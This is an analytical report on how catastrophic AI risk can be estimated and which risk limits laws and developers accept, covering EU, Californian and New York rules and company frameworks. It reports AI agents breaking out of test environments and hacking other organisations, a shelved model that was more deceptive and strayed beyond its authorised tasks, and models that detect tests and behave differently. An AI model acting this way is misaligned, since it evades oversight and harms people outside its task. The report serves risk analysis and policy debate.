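If a catastrophe has a constant yearly probability p, the chance of seeing none in T years is about e^(−pT), which falls to 5% when p × T is about 3. Showing with 95% confidence that the probability is below p therefore takes about 3/p years without a catastrophe, a result known as the *rule of three*. A limit of 1 in 1,000 takes 3,000 years to confirm, and the extended British limit of 1 in a million takes three million.

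Running many copies of a model shortens the time needed to estimate its risk by less than the number of copies suggests, because the copies share the same flaws and face the same attackers. A clean record for one model is also weak evidence about the safety of a more capable successor.

Software engineers faced this problem long before AI developers did. In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993), Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini considered software that must almost never fail, such as an airliner's flight controls. Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) calculate in *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* that the aviation limit of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours equals one per 114,155 years of continuous flight. By the rule of three, a test fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have to fly continuously for about 340 years without a catastrophic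 failure to confirm that limit with 95% confidence. Littlewood and Strigini also showed that someone with no strong prior opinion who watches a program run for 1,000 hours without failing should give it only about even odds of running for another 1,000 without failing.

Aviation regulators accept the one-in-a-billion figure without such a test. Engineers measure how often individual parts fail, which takes far less time, and calculate how often several would fail together. If two independent pumps each fail once in 100,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour about once in ten billion hours. For software, regulators set an *assurance level* according to how bad a failure would be, rather than asking for a measured failure rate. A higher level requires more rigorous development and checking. Decades of flights and accident investigations then show whether the whole approach works.

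AI developers could copy the rigorous development but not the risk calculation. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) points out that engineers can divide a power grid into components with known failure rates, but not a modern AI model. A model may also fail in ways its designers never considered, and no one has a long record of frontier AI to check an estimate against.

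Testing is more informative about a single step on the way to a catastrophe, such as getting past a filter. If testers make 3,000 varied attempts to get past the filter and all of them fail, the rule of three puts the success rate below 1 in 1,000 per attempt, with 95% confidence. But even at a rate of 1 in 1,000, an attacker who can make 5,000 attempts will almost certainly succeed at least once. The figure also applies only to attempts like the testers', and real attackers look for different ones.

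More fundamentally, tests of a model's abilities give only a lower bound on what it can do, but calling it safe requires an upper bound. When a model fails a dangerous task, testers don't know whether it lacks the ability or they prompted it in the wrong way.

This evidence is getting weaker as models improve. Wisakanto and colleagues note that testers struggle with models that can detect a test and adapt to it, because good behaviour in a test is then weaker evidence of good behaviour in use. Developers can partly compensate by reading the reasoning models write before answering, but this works only while models reason in writing and the writing reflects how they reach their answers. If a new model shows less of its reasoning than the last one did, the estimate of its risk needs a wider margin of error, even if the test scores are the same.

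### When the estimate's own reasoning may be wrong

Since nobody can observe very small risks directly, analysts have to calculate them, and calculations can be wrong. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, argue that this puts a floor under how small a risk anyone can credibly claim. A safety report gives the probability of catastrophe on the assumption that its own argument is sound. Let X be the catastrophe and A the argument being sound. Then the probability that matters is

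P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Suppose a report estimates the risk at one in a billion. If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the argument contains a serious flaw, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe if it does, the overall risk is just over one in a million. That is about 1,000 times the report's estimate, and almost all of it comes from the possibility of error.

A 1 in 1,000 chance that the report has a serious flaw is an optimistic assumption. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers would be retracted if every paper received as much scrutiny as those in leading journals. Hospital staff get the dose wrong in about 1% to 2% of cases, even though a life may depend on it. Experts in the hard sciences make large mistakes too. In 1954 American weapons designers expected a hydrogen bomb test, Castle Bravo, to yield 4 to 8 megatons.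 It yielded 15 because their model left out the contribution of one form of lithium, and the fallout killed a Japanese fisherman.

Their main case is the fear that particle colliders might destroy the Earth. One analysis put the danger from a collider in New York at less than two in a billion per year, using an argument of about 30 steps. If each step had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the chance that the argument fails somewhere would be about 0.3%, more than a million times the risk it reported. The argument did have a gap. It treated the Earth's survival as evidence of safety, but if the Earth had been destroyed, nobody would have been around to observe it. The collider had been running for five years before anyone noticed the gap. Later work closed it and found the risk even lower.

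Suppose, with invented figures, that an AI developer reports a yearly risk of catastrophe of 1 in 10 million, against a limit of 1 in a million. An outside reviewer thinks there is a 1 in 20 chance that the report is badly wrong, perhaps because testers missed an important ability, and that the yearly risk in that case would be 1 in 1,000. That possibility alone contributes a yearly risk of 1 in 20,000, which is 50 times the limit. The total would hardly change if the developer had reported 1 in a trillion instead.

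A second argument helps if it doesn't share the first one's weaknesses. If each has a 1 in 20 chance of failing, independently of the other, the chance that both fail is 1 in 400, and the contribution falls to 1 in 400,000. But if half of each argument's chance of failure comes from the same set of tests, the chance that both fail is at least 1 in 40, and the contribution stays at 1 in 40,000 or more. Physicists took this approach with the Large Hadron Collider. They argued that any black holes it made would evaporate, that even if some were stable, they would probably be unable to shed their electric charge, and that stable, neutral ones would either grow too slowly to matter or would already have destroyed stars that astronomers can still see.

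One objection is that a flawed argument could also overstate the risk. Ord and colleagues accept this for ordinary risks, but an estimate of one in a billion leaves almost no room for the true risk to be lower and a great deal of room for it to be higher. Another objection is that their argument would forbid everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't end the world. They answer that *not* dropping it seems just as likely to end the world, so the two possibilities cancel out.

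The weakest part of the argument is the estimate of how likely a catastrophe is if the report is wrong, because the result depends heavily on this probability and nobody can measure it. In the AI example, a reviewer who chose 1 in 100,000 instead of 1 in 1,000 would have approved the model. Ord and colleagues admit that "we really have very little idea" what the probability is for the collider. Many physicists would say it is minute, since the collider has no way to destroy anything under any accepted theory. This defence is harder for AI developers to use because their own safety frameworks describe how a model could contribute to a catastrophe. If a report wrongly dismisses one of those routes, a real danger remains.

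Critics cannot inflate every risk estimate by allowing for the chance that the argument behind it is flawed. If a developer puts the yearly risk at 1 in 100, this allowance hardly changes the figure. *Pascal's mugging* is the worry that people could block any activity by inventing a terrible enough outcome with a tiny probability. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) argues that this worry doesn't apply to AI because the claimed probabilities of disaster are "very far from tiny".

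A regulator can set a risk limit so strict that it is meaningless. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that one of the physicists who assessed the Large Hadron Collider spoke of probabilities below 10^−40. No human argument is reliable enough to support such a figure. If a regulator set the risk limit for an AI model at one in a billion, developers could not credibly show that they met it unless they had several independent reasons to believe that the model was safe.

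### Attempts to put numbers on AI risk

The most detailed public estimates concern cybercrime. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), from a project led by the research organisation SaferAI, models nine kinds of attack, from amateur phishing to espionage by a leading state. Each model multiplies the number of attackers by the number of attacks each one makes per year, the chance that an attack succeeds, and the damage if it does. The chance of success is the product of the chances of completing each step, such as getting into the network, gaining administrator privileges and encrypting the files.

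In one scenario, criminal groups hold small firms' data to ransom. Murray and colleagues assumed that without AI, ten groups would each make 200 attacks a year, 6.4% of the attacks would succeed, and each success would cause about $0.8 million of damage. The total is about $102 million a year. To check the ransom part of this figure, they scaled it up to all ransomware criminals and got about $600 million a year, fairly close to the $813 million in payments that one analytics firm reported for 2024.

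Estimating what AI adds is harder. Murray and colleagues chose tasks of increasing difficulty from two public tests of hacking ability, and asked nine cybersecurity experts how each number would change if attackers had an AI that could solve a given task. The experts gave a best guess and a plausible range, discussed their differences, and answered again. This took so long that they covered only the small-firm ransomware scenario. For all nine scenarios, Murray and colleagues also had a language model simulate five different experts, and combined the answers by drawing 100,000 random samples.

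For the ransomware scenario, the simulated experts' most likely figure for annual losses with the AI of late 2025 was $103 million. The 90% range ran from $8.8 million to $1.75 billion, so the top was about 200 times the bottom. With an AI that could solve every task in the two tests, probably a better guide to current models, the most likely figure was $196 million and the range was $30 million to $2.9 billion. From the late-2025 estimates, a developer could report that AI had changed losses very little by quoting only the most likely figure, or that it had raised them 17-fold by quoting the top of the range.

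The results also depended on the choice of expert, with human experts predicting much larger increases than simulated ones, in some cases more than ten times as large. Experts also differed in how well they judged their own uncertainty. An expert whose guess is far from everyone else's has reason to give a wide range, and some did, but for others the width of the range was almost unrelated to how far their guess was from the rest. In two of the nine scenarios, current AI appeared to *reduce* the damage. Murray and colleagues attribute this partly to the simulated experts, who expected AI tools to hinder attackers and gave narrower ranges than the baseline had.

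Murray and colleagues advise against using the models' exact numbers for decisions, and the results cannot yet be compared directly with an acceptance criterion. In the models, attackers have full use of the AI, as if it had no working safeguards, so the results estimate the risk before mitigation. To get the residual risk, analysts would have to multiply these estimates by the chance that an attacker gets past the safeguards, which is just as hard to estimate. The models also produce average yearly losses, but checking a risk limit requires the probability of a loss above some size. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that rare, extreme outcomes may account for much of the expected harm and need separate modelling.

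Their modelling is still the right approach because someone who disputes the $102 million can identify which of the four numbers is wrong, and future losses will show who was right. Cybercrime is unusually well suited to this because attacks happen constantly. Engineered epidemics and loss of control have no comparable record, so analysts must rely much more heavily on experts. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) defends this by noting that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission also uses expert judgement to estimate the risk from reactors. But reactor experts can draw on a known design and measured failure rates. Opinions about AI are less settled, and in the survey of researchers that Jones cites, the median estimate of existential risk changed with the question.

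Wisakanto and colleagues deal with this by asking for less precise estimates. Their method adapts *probabilistic risk assessment*, which engineers developed for spacecraft and nuclear plants. Assessors list a system's abilities, its specialist knowledge and what it has access to, then trace how each could lead to harm in society. They place the likelihood and severity of each harm in broad bands, such as between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000, and record the evidence and assumptions behind each choice. A workbook combines the results into a report card covering all the risks assessed.

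Ranges show uncertainty better than single figures, but they widen when analysts combine them. Suppose a catastrophe requires four steps, and assessors know the probability of each to within a tenfold range. In the worst case, the combined range is 10,000-fold. If the errors are independent and partly cancel out, the 90% range is still about 80-fold. Such a loose estimate can support a decision when the whole range is on one side of the limit. When the range includes the limit, the decision depends on who bears the burden of proof, which a better calculation won't settle.

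### Deciding without a reliable number

The simplest remedy is a safety margin, which the European code already requires. Its size should depend on how wrong estimates tend to be. If AI risk estimates were as uncertain as the ransomware figures, where the top of the range is 17 times the most likely value, a developer would need a best estimate of about one-seventeenth of the limit to be 95% confident of meeting it. Even this margin would cover only the errors that the estimators thought of, and an ability that nobody tested for could add more risk than any margin based on the spread of experts' guesses allows for.

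Analysts can avoid some estimates by assuming the worst and calculating an *upper bound* on the risk. If a small model knows no more about viruses than a school textbook, they can assume that every safeguard fails and still conclude that the model adds almost nothing to the risk of an epidemic. This method stops working as models become more capable. Suppose 50 people a year want to start an epidemic, all of them get past the safeguards, and the model could raise each person's chance of success by up to 1 percentage point. The upper bound is then about 40% a year, which is too high for release under almost any standard, even if the true risk is thousands of times lower. The developer then has to show that its safeguards work, which again requires estimating how well they work.

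Campos and colleagues propose setting requirements for ability and safeguards in pairs. Once a model reaches a given score on a dangerous task, its safeguards must reach a given level of effectiveness, or development stops until they do. Staff can check both figures without calculating a probability every time. But whoever sets the pairs must work out how ability and safeguards together affect the risk of harm, so the difficult estimate must still be made once. Where severity is hard to quantify, Campos and colleagues would describe the harm in words and limit only its probability. Their example is a limit of 10% per year on the chance that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. This form of limit is sensible, although 10% is very high.

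Safety cases can rest on reasoned argument instead of a single number. The British nuclear industry has used them since 1965. A good safety case breaks a broad claim, such as "this system will not lead to a catastrophe", into narrower claims and connects each to its evidence with an explicit argument. Feakins and colleagues criticise a published AI example for leaving out that argument. The example offers only test results to support the claim that a system poses no risk of new kinds of cyberattack, and doesn't explain why those results would justify it.

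Safety cases have two well-known weaknesses. Companies may write them to satisfy an inspector after making all the important decisions, which engineers call "paper safety". They can also be brittle, as Wisakanto and colleagues observe, because one false claim can invalidate the whole argument. If a case depends on ten claims and each is 99% likely to be true, there is almost a 10% chance that at least one is false. A false claim need not lead to disaster, but by the reasoning of Ord and colleagues, such a case could support a risk estimate of one in a million only if other safeguards would still hold when a claim failed. Writing the case down lets a reviewer see which claims have no such backup.

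When evidence is insufficient, developers need a *conservative default*, a rule about what to assume. They could treat a model as having a dangerous ability until tests and other evidence give good reason to think it doesn't. This reverses the usual practice, in which an ability counts only once somebody has demonstrated it. The drawback is false alarms, which do little harm if the response is to add monitoring or guard the model's files more closely, but much more if the response is to withhold a useful model for a year. Developers should therefore adopt safeguards that impose little burden even when the evidence is weak, and focus most of their testing on decisions that are hard or impossible to reverse, such as publishing weights.

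### Whether developers claim too much confidence

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that considers advanced AI extremely dangerous, published the sharpest criticism of how developers handle this uncertainty, *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*. In the paper, Collman, Rogero and Brewer speak for themselves rather than for MIRI as a whole. They reviewed frameworks from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, dated between December 2023 and March 2025. They found that none stated in numbers how much residual risk the company would accept, and none provided for estimating any probabilities.

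The best evidence from Collman and colleagues is the wording of the frameworks. Google DeepMind described its safeguards for models that "pose risks of severe harm", but Collman and colleagues point out that the company can only mean models it has *assessed* as posing such risks. The assessment may have missed something, and the frameworks mostly make no allowance for that. Anthropic promised a compelling case that no threat it had left out posed a substantial risk, but in the same document it left out highly persuasive AI because it did not understand the threat well enough. Collman and colleagues argue that poor understanding of a danger is no reason to think it is small.

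They want each developer to publish its estimates of the total risk, the reliability of its safeguards, and the rate at which its tests miss dangers, along with the residual risk it will accept. They would allow guesses, as long as the developer explains and updates them. They suspect that developers avoid publishing these numbers because honest figures would alarm investors and politicians.

Defenders of the frameworks can answthat a company can leave out a risk estimate without claiming that its system is safe. It might privately put the risk at 5% and go ahead because it expects large benefits or thinks a rival would be more dangerous. That would show a high tolerance for risk, not unreasonable confidence. This is logically correct, but it hardly helps the developers, since the public would have even more reason to want the figure.

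A stronger objection to publishing estimates is that bad numbers can do harm. Koessler and colleagues warned that a hard limit gives companies an incentive to estimate low, and a published figure of 0.01% may reassure people who don't know how weak its basis is. Companies might also spend their effort defending the figure instead of reducing the risk. These are good reasons to publish ranges and assumptions instead of single figures, and to have outsiders review them. But they don't justify publishing nothing, because a developer that releases a model has already treated its risk as acceptable.

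Collman and colleagues set too strict a standard for superintelligent AI when they ask developers to "prevent any errors of this kind, globally and indefinitely". No amount of testing could show that a developer had met it, and the argument of Ord and colleagues implies that no safety report could either. If applied strictly, the standard would rule out superintelligence however good the safeguards were. Collman and colleagues might welcome that result, since they believe that disaster is the most likely outcome if anyone builds such a system now. But their case for publishing estimates does not depend on that belief, because someone who puts the risk at 1 in 10,000 has just as much reason to ask how a developer arrived at its figure.

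## What laws and developers now accept

European and American laws on frontier AI mostly let developers decide how much catastrophic risk is acceptable. The laws differ in whether developers must justify that decision to a regulator, and in what happens if they break their own rules.

### The European code

The fullest rule is in the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the part of the EU's code of practice that deals with systemic risk. For each systemic risk, signatories define measurable capability tiers, including at least one that the model has not reached. Their safety framework must outline the safeguards each tier requires and estimate when the company will have a model that exceeds the highest tier reached so far. Tiers are compulsory for weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of human control. For other risks, signatories may use a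 different criterion if tiers are unsuitable.

Signatories must also apply a safety margin. The chapter lists what the margin must take into account but does not set its size. Suppose a company's next tier starts when novices can complete 40% of a dangerous laboratory procedure with a model's help, and its new model gets them to 30% (the figures are invented). In the past, outside testers have raised such results by about eight points with better prompting, and the company expects new software tools to add five more after release. Together these bring the result to 43%, so the company should have the next tier's safeguards ready. A rival with the same test result and tier that allowed only five points would stay below the tier.

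Developers also choose where to set the tiers, which safeguards go with them, and whether to estimate probability and severity in numbers or only in words. They must explain these choices to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the rules. Before release, a signatory reports why it considers the risks acceptable, what foreseeable conditions would undermine that conclusion, and how it decided to proceed. It also gives the Office its unredacted framework within five business days of adopting it. The Office can therefore question details that the public can't see, but the company doesn't need the Office's agreement to release the model.

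In form this is a fixed limit, but each company sets its own, usually as a level of model ability. The chapter depends heavily on that limit because it judges safeguards by whether they keep the risk acceptable. In 2010 the Commission objected when medical device makers relied on their own criteria in much the same way. However, the device directive contained its own test of acceptable risk, which a manufacturer's criteria could contradict, whereas the AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and mitigate systemic risks without defining when they have done enough. It is still odd that European law gives the maker of an infusion pump less freedom to define acceptable risk than the maker of a model that might help to start an epidemic.

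Under one recital, appropriate measures will often have to be at least state of the art, unless a less advanced measure can conclusively rule out the risk. A developer that meets its own criterion might therefore still have to explain why it lacks a safeguard that its rivals use. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the chapter as a minimum standard of practice that may influence expectations worldwide.

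The chapter also contains a marginal-risk rule, which exempts signatories from applying its protections against theft to a model if anyone can download a more capable one. This comparison is reasonable, since a thief would gain little from the weaker model. But the exemption expands whenever a developer publishes a stronger model, even if publishing it was a mistake.

### Enforcement since August 2026

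The AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. The European Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, which sets out how the Commission may test models and conduct cases that could end in a fine, took effect eight days later. The act lets the Commission ask for a model's weights, its source code and any level of access that the developer's own employees have. The Commission can also require the developer to switch off logging of the evaluators' activity, which should make it harder for the developer to learn which tests the regulator uses and prepare its next model for them.

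The Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). Developers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about their duties under the Act. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reports more than 30 recipients in the United States, Europe and Asia. Most may have been asked only about copyright. *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (Nemko Digital, 2026) describes separate requests to selected developers of the most advanced models. The questions covered how the companies prevent people or other AI systems from stealing a model, what access they give outside evaluators, whether they act on the evaluators' recommendations, and how they monitor use after release. Good answers would show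 that safeguards exist, but not that the remaining risk is low enough.

In a series of incidents that summer, AI agents at OpenAI and Anthropic broke out of test environments and hacked other organisations. On 11 September a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models "in extreme cases", according to *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026). *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) relays a later report that the Commission had asked both companies how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessments in response. The last question comes closest to testing an acceptance criterion. Under the code, a signatory must reassess its whole framework after a serious incident or near miss that suggests a model's risks are unacceptable.

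Formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic could begin in December or January, according to Bloomberg, as cited in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The European Commission said it had only sent requests for information and was still assessing the replies. Fines can reach 3% of a company's yearly sales, or $600 million for a company with $20 billion in sales.

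The Commission may struggle to show that the Act applies. *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) raised the question of whether it covers models that escape from a test, and *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reported that lawyers dispute its reach. The Act exempts research, and both companies' incidents happened during testing. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. Signatories promise to apply their criteria to development and internal use as well as to market release, but if the exemption covers internal testing, that promise has little legal force at the stage when a model may first become dangerous.

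Even where the Act clearly applies, the AI Office depends on what developers tell it. Uuk describes an open letter to EU leaders in which three civil society groups argued that the most demanding duties rest on companies' own declarations and that the EU should be able to verify evaluation results itself. The criticism is fair because a company that tests badly can place a dangerous model in too low a tier without lying. The people who led the drafting of the chapter had made a related call in 2025 for the Office's AI safety unit to grow to 100 staff.

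### California and New York

California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, including the risk from models they use internally. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* notes that a company can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, although it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. The law does not specify how much risk a framework may accept, so a company could be fined for missing a strict criterion but not for meeting a lax one. This gives companies a reason to publish lax or vague criteria.

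New York nearly adopted a different approach. The RAISE bill, as the State Senate printed it in 2025, would have barred large developers from deploying a frontier model if doing so "would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm", defined as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. This acceptance criterion, written by legislators, would have applied regardless of what a company's own framework allowed.

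The bill did not define "unreasonable". In the release decision described earlier, a court that weighed costs against benefits, as in negligence cases, would probably have required Safeguard A but not the far more expensive Safeguard B. However, because the ban concerned the risk of deploying the model and not just the choice of safeguards, a court could have found a 1 in 5,000 yearly chance of 10,000 deaths unreasonable even after the developer had added every affordable safeguard.

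New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators to rewrite it. The State Senate's amending bill repeals the original article and replaces it with rules much closer to California's.

| | Bill as printed in 2025 | Amending bill |
|---|---|---|
| Ban based on the level of risk | No deployment if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | None |
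| Smallest catastrophe covered | 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage |
| Outside checks | An independent audit every year | The developer describes how it uses third parties |
| Internal use | Counts as deployment, except for development and testing | The developer regularly sends the state summaries of its risk assessments |
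| Maximum fine | $10 million, then $30 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

The amending bill forbids large developers to operate a frontier model in New York without filing a disclosure statement, but the statement identifies the company's owners and contacts, not the danger of its models. The idea of care remains only in the bill's opening findings, which say that collective safety will depend partly on developers "taking due care" in proportion to foreseeable risks. A judge might use that phrase to interpret the law, but it does not create a duty.

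Supporters of the change can argue that "unreasonable" gave developers too little guidance before release, and that a court would probably define it only after a disaster. Officials can more easily check whether a company has published a document and followed it. The new version also improves on the old one by covering smaller catastrophes and by requiring a company that materially changes its framework to publish a justification within 30 days, so it can't quietly weaken its promises. Disclosure lets New Yorkers see what risk a company has accepted, but it gives no official the authority to refuse that risk. A first fine would be at most 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue, which by definition exceeds $500 million.

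### Proposals in Washington

US senators have discussed a federal *duty of care*, a legal obligation to take reasonable precautions against harming others. According to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026), negotiators were debating in mid-September whether AI companies should have to show that they take such precautions, and whether the commerce secretary could ask for proof.

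Requiring companies to demonstrate their precautions would put the burden of proof on them, as ALARP does, but without ALARP's gross disproportion test. The duty would also be weaker than New York's original ban in one respect, because compliance would depend on whether the company took "reasonable precautions", not on whether an "unreasonable risk" remained. A company that took every reasonable precaution and still had a very dangerous model would satisfy the duty but could have violated the ban.

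The senators were still negotiating when Reuters reported on the idea. Like the sponsors of the FRONTIER Act, they will have to start again in the new Congress if they do not pass a bill before January.

Anthropic's draft bill, which Politico obtained in October, sets out when the government may stop a model. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) reports that evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would periodically examine a developer and its models. The developer could pay them if this did not affect their independence. An evaluator who found a potential catastrophic risk from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control would have to tell the department within 72 hours. To block the release, the department would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington, and no other agency could suspend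 the model.

Anthropic's draft would require the government to prove the danger, so uncertainty would count in the company's favour, whereas under the British duty it counts against the company. Because estimates of catastrophic risk are so uncertain, the government might lose in court even when the risk was high. This is a greater weakness than the draft's harm threshold, which TechSpot mocks because it seems to tolerate 49 deaths, an objection that applies to any numerical threshold.

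An advantage of Anthropic's approach is that a judge could stop officials from blocking a model to punish a company they disliked. But a law could keep the judge and still require the developer to prove that its model was safe enough. In early November the text was still only a company's proposal, and Anthropic had agreed to reconsider the risk thresholds in it.

### What companies promise

These laws mostly hold developers to their own frameworks, so much of what they require depends on how those frameworks are worded. Companies revise their frameworks often, but the versions that five of them published in 2025 described acceptable risk loosely.

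Anthropic's policy of May 2025 promised safeguards that would keep risks "below acceptable levels". OpenAI's framework of April 2025 required safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. Google DeepMind's framework of February 2025 allowed general release of a model with dangerous abilities once a corporate governance body had judged the safety case "adequate". All three standards resemble a fixed limit on risk, but none gives a number. Because OpenAI's safeguards need only "sufficiently" minimize risk, the company can stop when it thinks it has done enough, even if it could reduce the risk further.

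Meta's February 2025 framework was closer to a marginal-risk standard. Its most serious category covered models that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario. A model that gave attackers only information they could already get elsewhere would not meet that description, however dangerous the information was.

xAI published actual numbers in August 2025 and called them risk acceptance criteria. Its models were to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries, such as requests for help with weapons, and to lie less than half the time on a test of honesty. Outsiders could check those figures, which is a real advantage over "adequate". But they measure behaviour in tests, not the probability of a catastrophe. At a rate just under 1 in 20, someone who sent 100 such requests would get about five answers. A model that lied in 49% of the test's cases would also have passed.

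The people who approve a release generally belong to the company. Under the 2025 versions, Anthropic's chief executive decided together with an internal Responsible Scaling Officer. OpenAI's leadership decided after hearing from an internal advisory group, and a committee of its board could overrule the decision. These arrangements can prevent a product manager from approving a model alone, but the public, which would bear the risk, has no vote.

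Some frameworks also let a company relax its safeguards if competitors go ahead without them. OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable protection. It promised to first confirm that the danger had changed, announce the adjustment, and check that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase overall risk. Anthropic said in its 2025 policy that it might lower its required safeguards in similar circumstances because its own contribution to the risk would be small. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy and dropped its promise to hold back even if competitors did not. Google DeepMind presented its recommended safeguards as measures for the whole industry, since they would protect society only if other companies adopted them too.

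Such clauses share the main weakness of marginal-risk tests, which is that total risk can keep rising. OpenAI's conditions reduce that danger because a public announcement gives regulators a chance to respond. The conditions would work better if someone outside the company judged whether the overall risk had increased.

### Scoring the frameworks

SaferAI's *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* is the most detailed comparison of these documents. It scores 12 companies on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses, evaluates and treats risks, and how it assigns responsibility for decisions. For each company, the paper gives a score on every criterion, along with the reasoning behind it, supporting quotations and a suggested improvement.

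Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%, with a median of 18%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, three times the median, so the low scores are at least partly due to companies not adopting practices that others already follow.

Every company scored below 25% on stating a risk tolerance, the maximum probability and severity of harm it will accept. The frameworks often relied on terms such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition, in numbers or words. The study gives two reasons for stating a tolerance. Without one, outsiders have to infer how much risk a company accepts from its choice of safeguards, which is hard to do. A stated tolerance also makes it obvious when the company later accepts more risk. The study found that some companies had weakened their commitments without a clear justification.

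Copying rivals would help a company less in risk analysis and evaluation, the category that includes risk tolerance, than in other areas. A company with all the best existing practices would still have scored only 39% in this category, compared with 75% in governance. Companies can adopt boards, audits and risk officers from other industries, but not a reliable method for estimating the chance of an AI catastrophe.

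Many of the frameworks also left important steps, including pausing development, to the company's discretion, using phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate". It was often unclear who could veto a release. Seven of the 12 companies scored zero for involving internal auditors, and only Anthropic described an executive risk officer's role in detail.

The scores are limited evidence of safety. They measure written commitments, so a careful company that writes little can score lower than a careless one that writes well. The benchmark is also based on a risk management framework that SaferAI researchers helped to write, and someone who preferred safety cases to stated tolerances might weight the criteria differently. Neither objection undermines the finding on risk tolerance, because readers can check for themselves whether a framework states a limit.

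### A model that OpenAI held back

Vague criteria can still lead a company to refuse a release. Reuters reported on 28 September that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October 2026. Saachi Jain, who leads safety at OpenAI, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which examine whether a model behaves as its developer intends. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within its authorised tasks.

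OpenAI's standards were strict enough that it gave up or postponed the revenue from a nearly finished product. They appear to have covered the model's behaviour as well as its abilities. OpenAI's 2025 framework set thresholds only for biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement, so a standard for deception must have come from a later version or another internal rule.

Jain said what kind of test the model failed but not what the pass mark was. An outsider would need to know how often the model deceived people, what rate OpenAI would have tolerated, and what harm the company expected at that rate. Jain also didn't say whether OpenAI considered the model's benefits or would have decided differently if a rival had already released something similar. Without the pass mark, outsiders can't tell whether GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November, met the standard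 its predecessor had missed or an easier one.

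## Who may accept a risk to everyone else

OpenAI wrote the standard that GPT-6.1 Astra failed, tested the model against it, and decided what to do about the result. The people whom a dangerous release would have exposed took no part in any of these steps. The argument that a developer should not set its own acceptance criterion has four premises:

1. Most of the people exposed have not consented to the risk.
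2. The gains and the losses fall on different people.
3. The loss can exceed anything the developer could pay.
4. The developer profits from a favourable estimate of the risk.

### Testing the premises

A customer who accepts a developer's terms of service may accept the risk of a bad answer, but not the risk of an epidemic that another customer starts. People who never use the model have accepted neither risk. British regulators give some weight to consent, and their limit on individual risk is ten times stricter for the public than for workers, who at least chose the job and are paid for it.

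Missing consent alone cannot rule out an activity, because drivers and airlines also endanger people who never agreed to it. The Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson points out that if everyone exposed had to consent, each person could veto almost anything anyone else did. Societies therefore need a substitute for consent, usually a decision by an elected government. A developer's decision is a poor substitute because the public did not choose the developer and cannot remove it. An American law is a better substitute for Americans, but not for someone in Kenya who might die in the same AI-enabled epidemic and cannot vote for Congress.

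The premise about gains and losses is only partly true. If AI killed everyone, the developer's staff and shareholders would die too, and useful medicines can reach people who never use a model. The gains are still very unequal. Suppose a release carries a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing everyone. If a life is valued at $10 million, that risk costs each person about $1,000. An engineer whose shares would rise by $2 million has a good reason to accept it, while someone who would gain $50 does not. Sharing the danger doesn't make the engineer a fair judge of whether everyone else should accept it.

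A developer with billions in revenue could pay for damage just above the $1 billion threshold in American laws, but not for a much larger disaster. Suppose a company worth $500 billion runs a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of causing $10 trillion of damage. The public's expected loss is $10 billion a year, while the company's is at most $500 million, because it cannot lose more than it is worth. A safeguard that halves the risk for $2 billion would save the public $5 billion but the company only $250 million, so the company would not have enough reason to buy it just to avoid lawsuits. Governments sometimes permit activities, such as nuclear power, whose operators could not pay for the worst accident, but in those cases a regulator also controls the risk.

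A developer benefits from a low estimate of the risk, but it also has reason to be careful, since a disaster could destroy the company. Governments also have conflicts of interest because they want tax revenue and a lead over rival countries.

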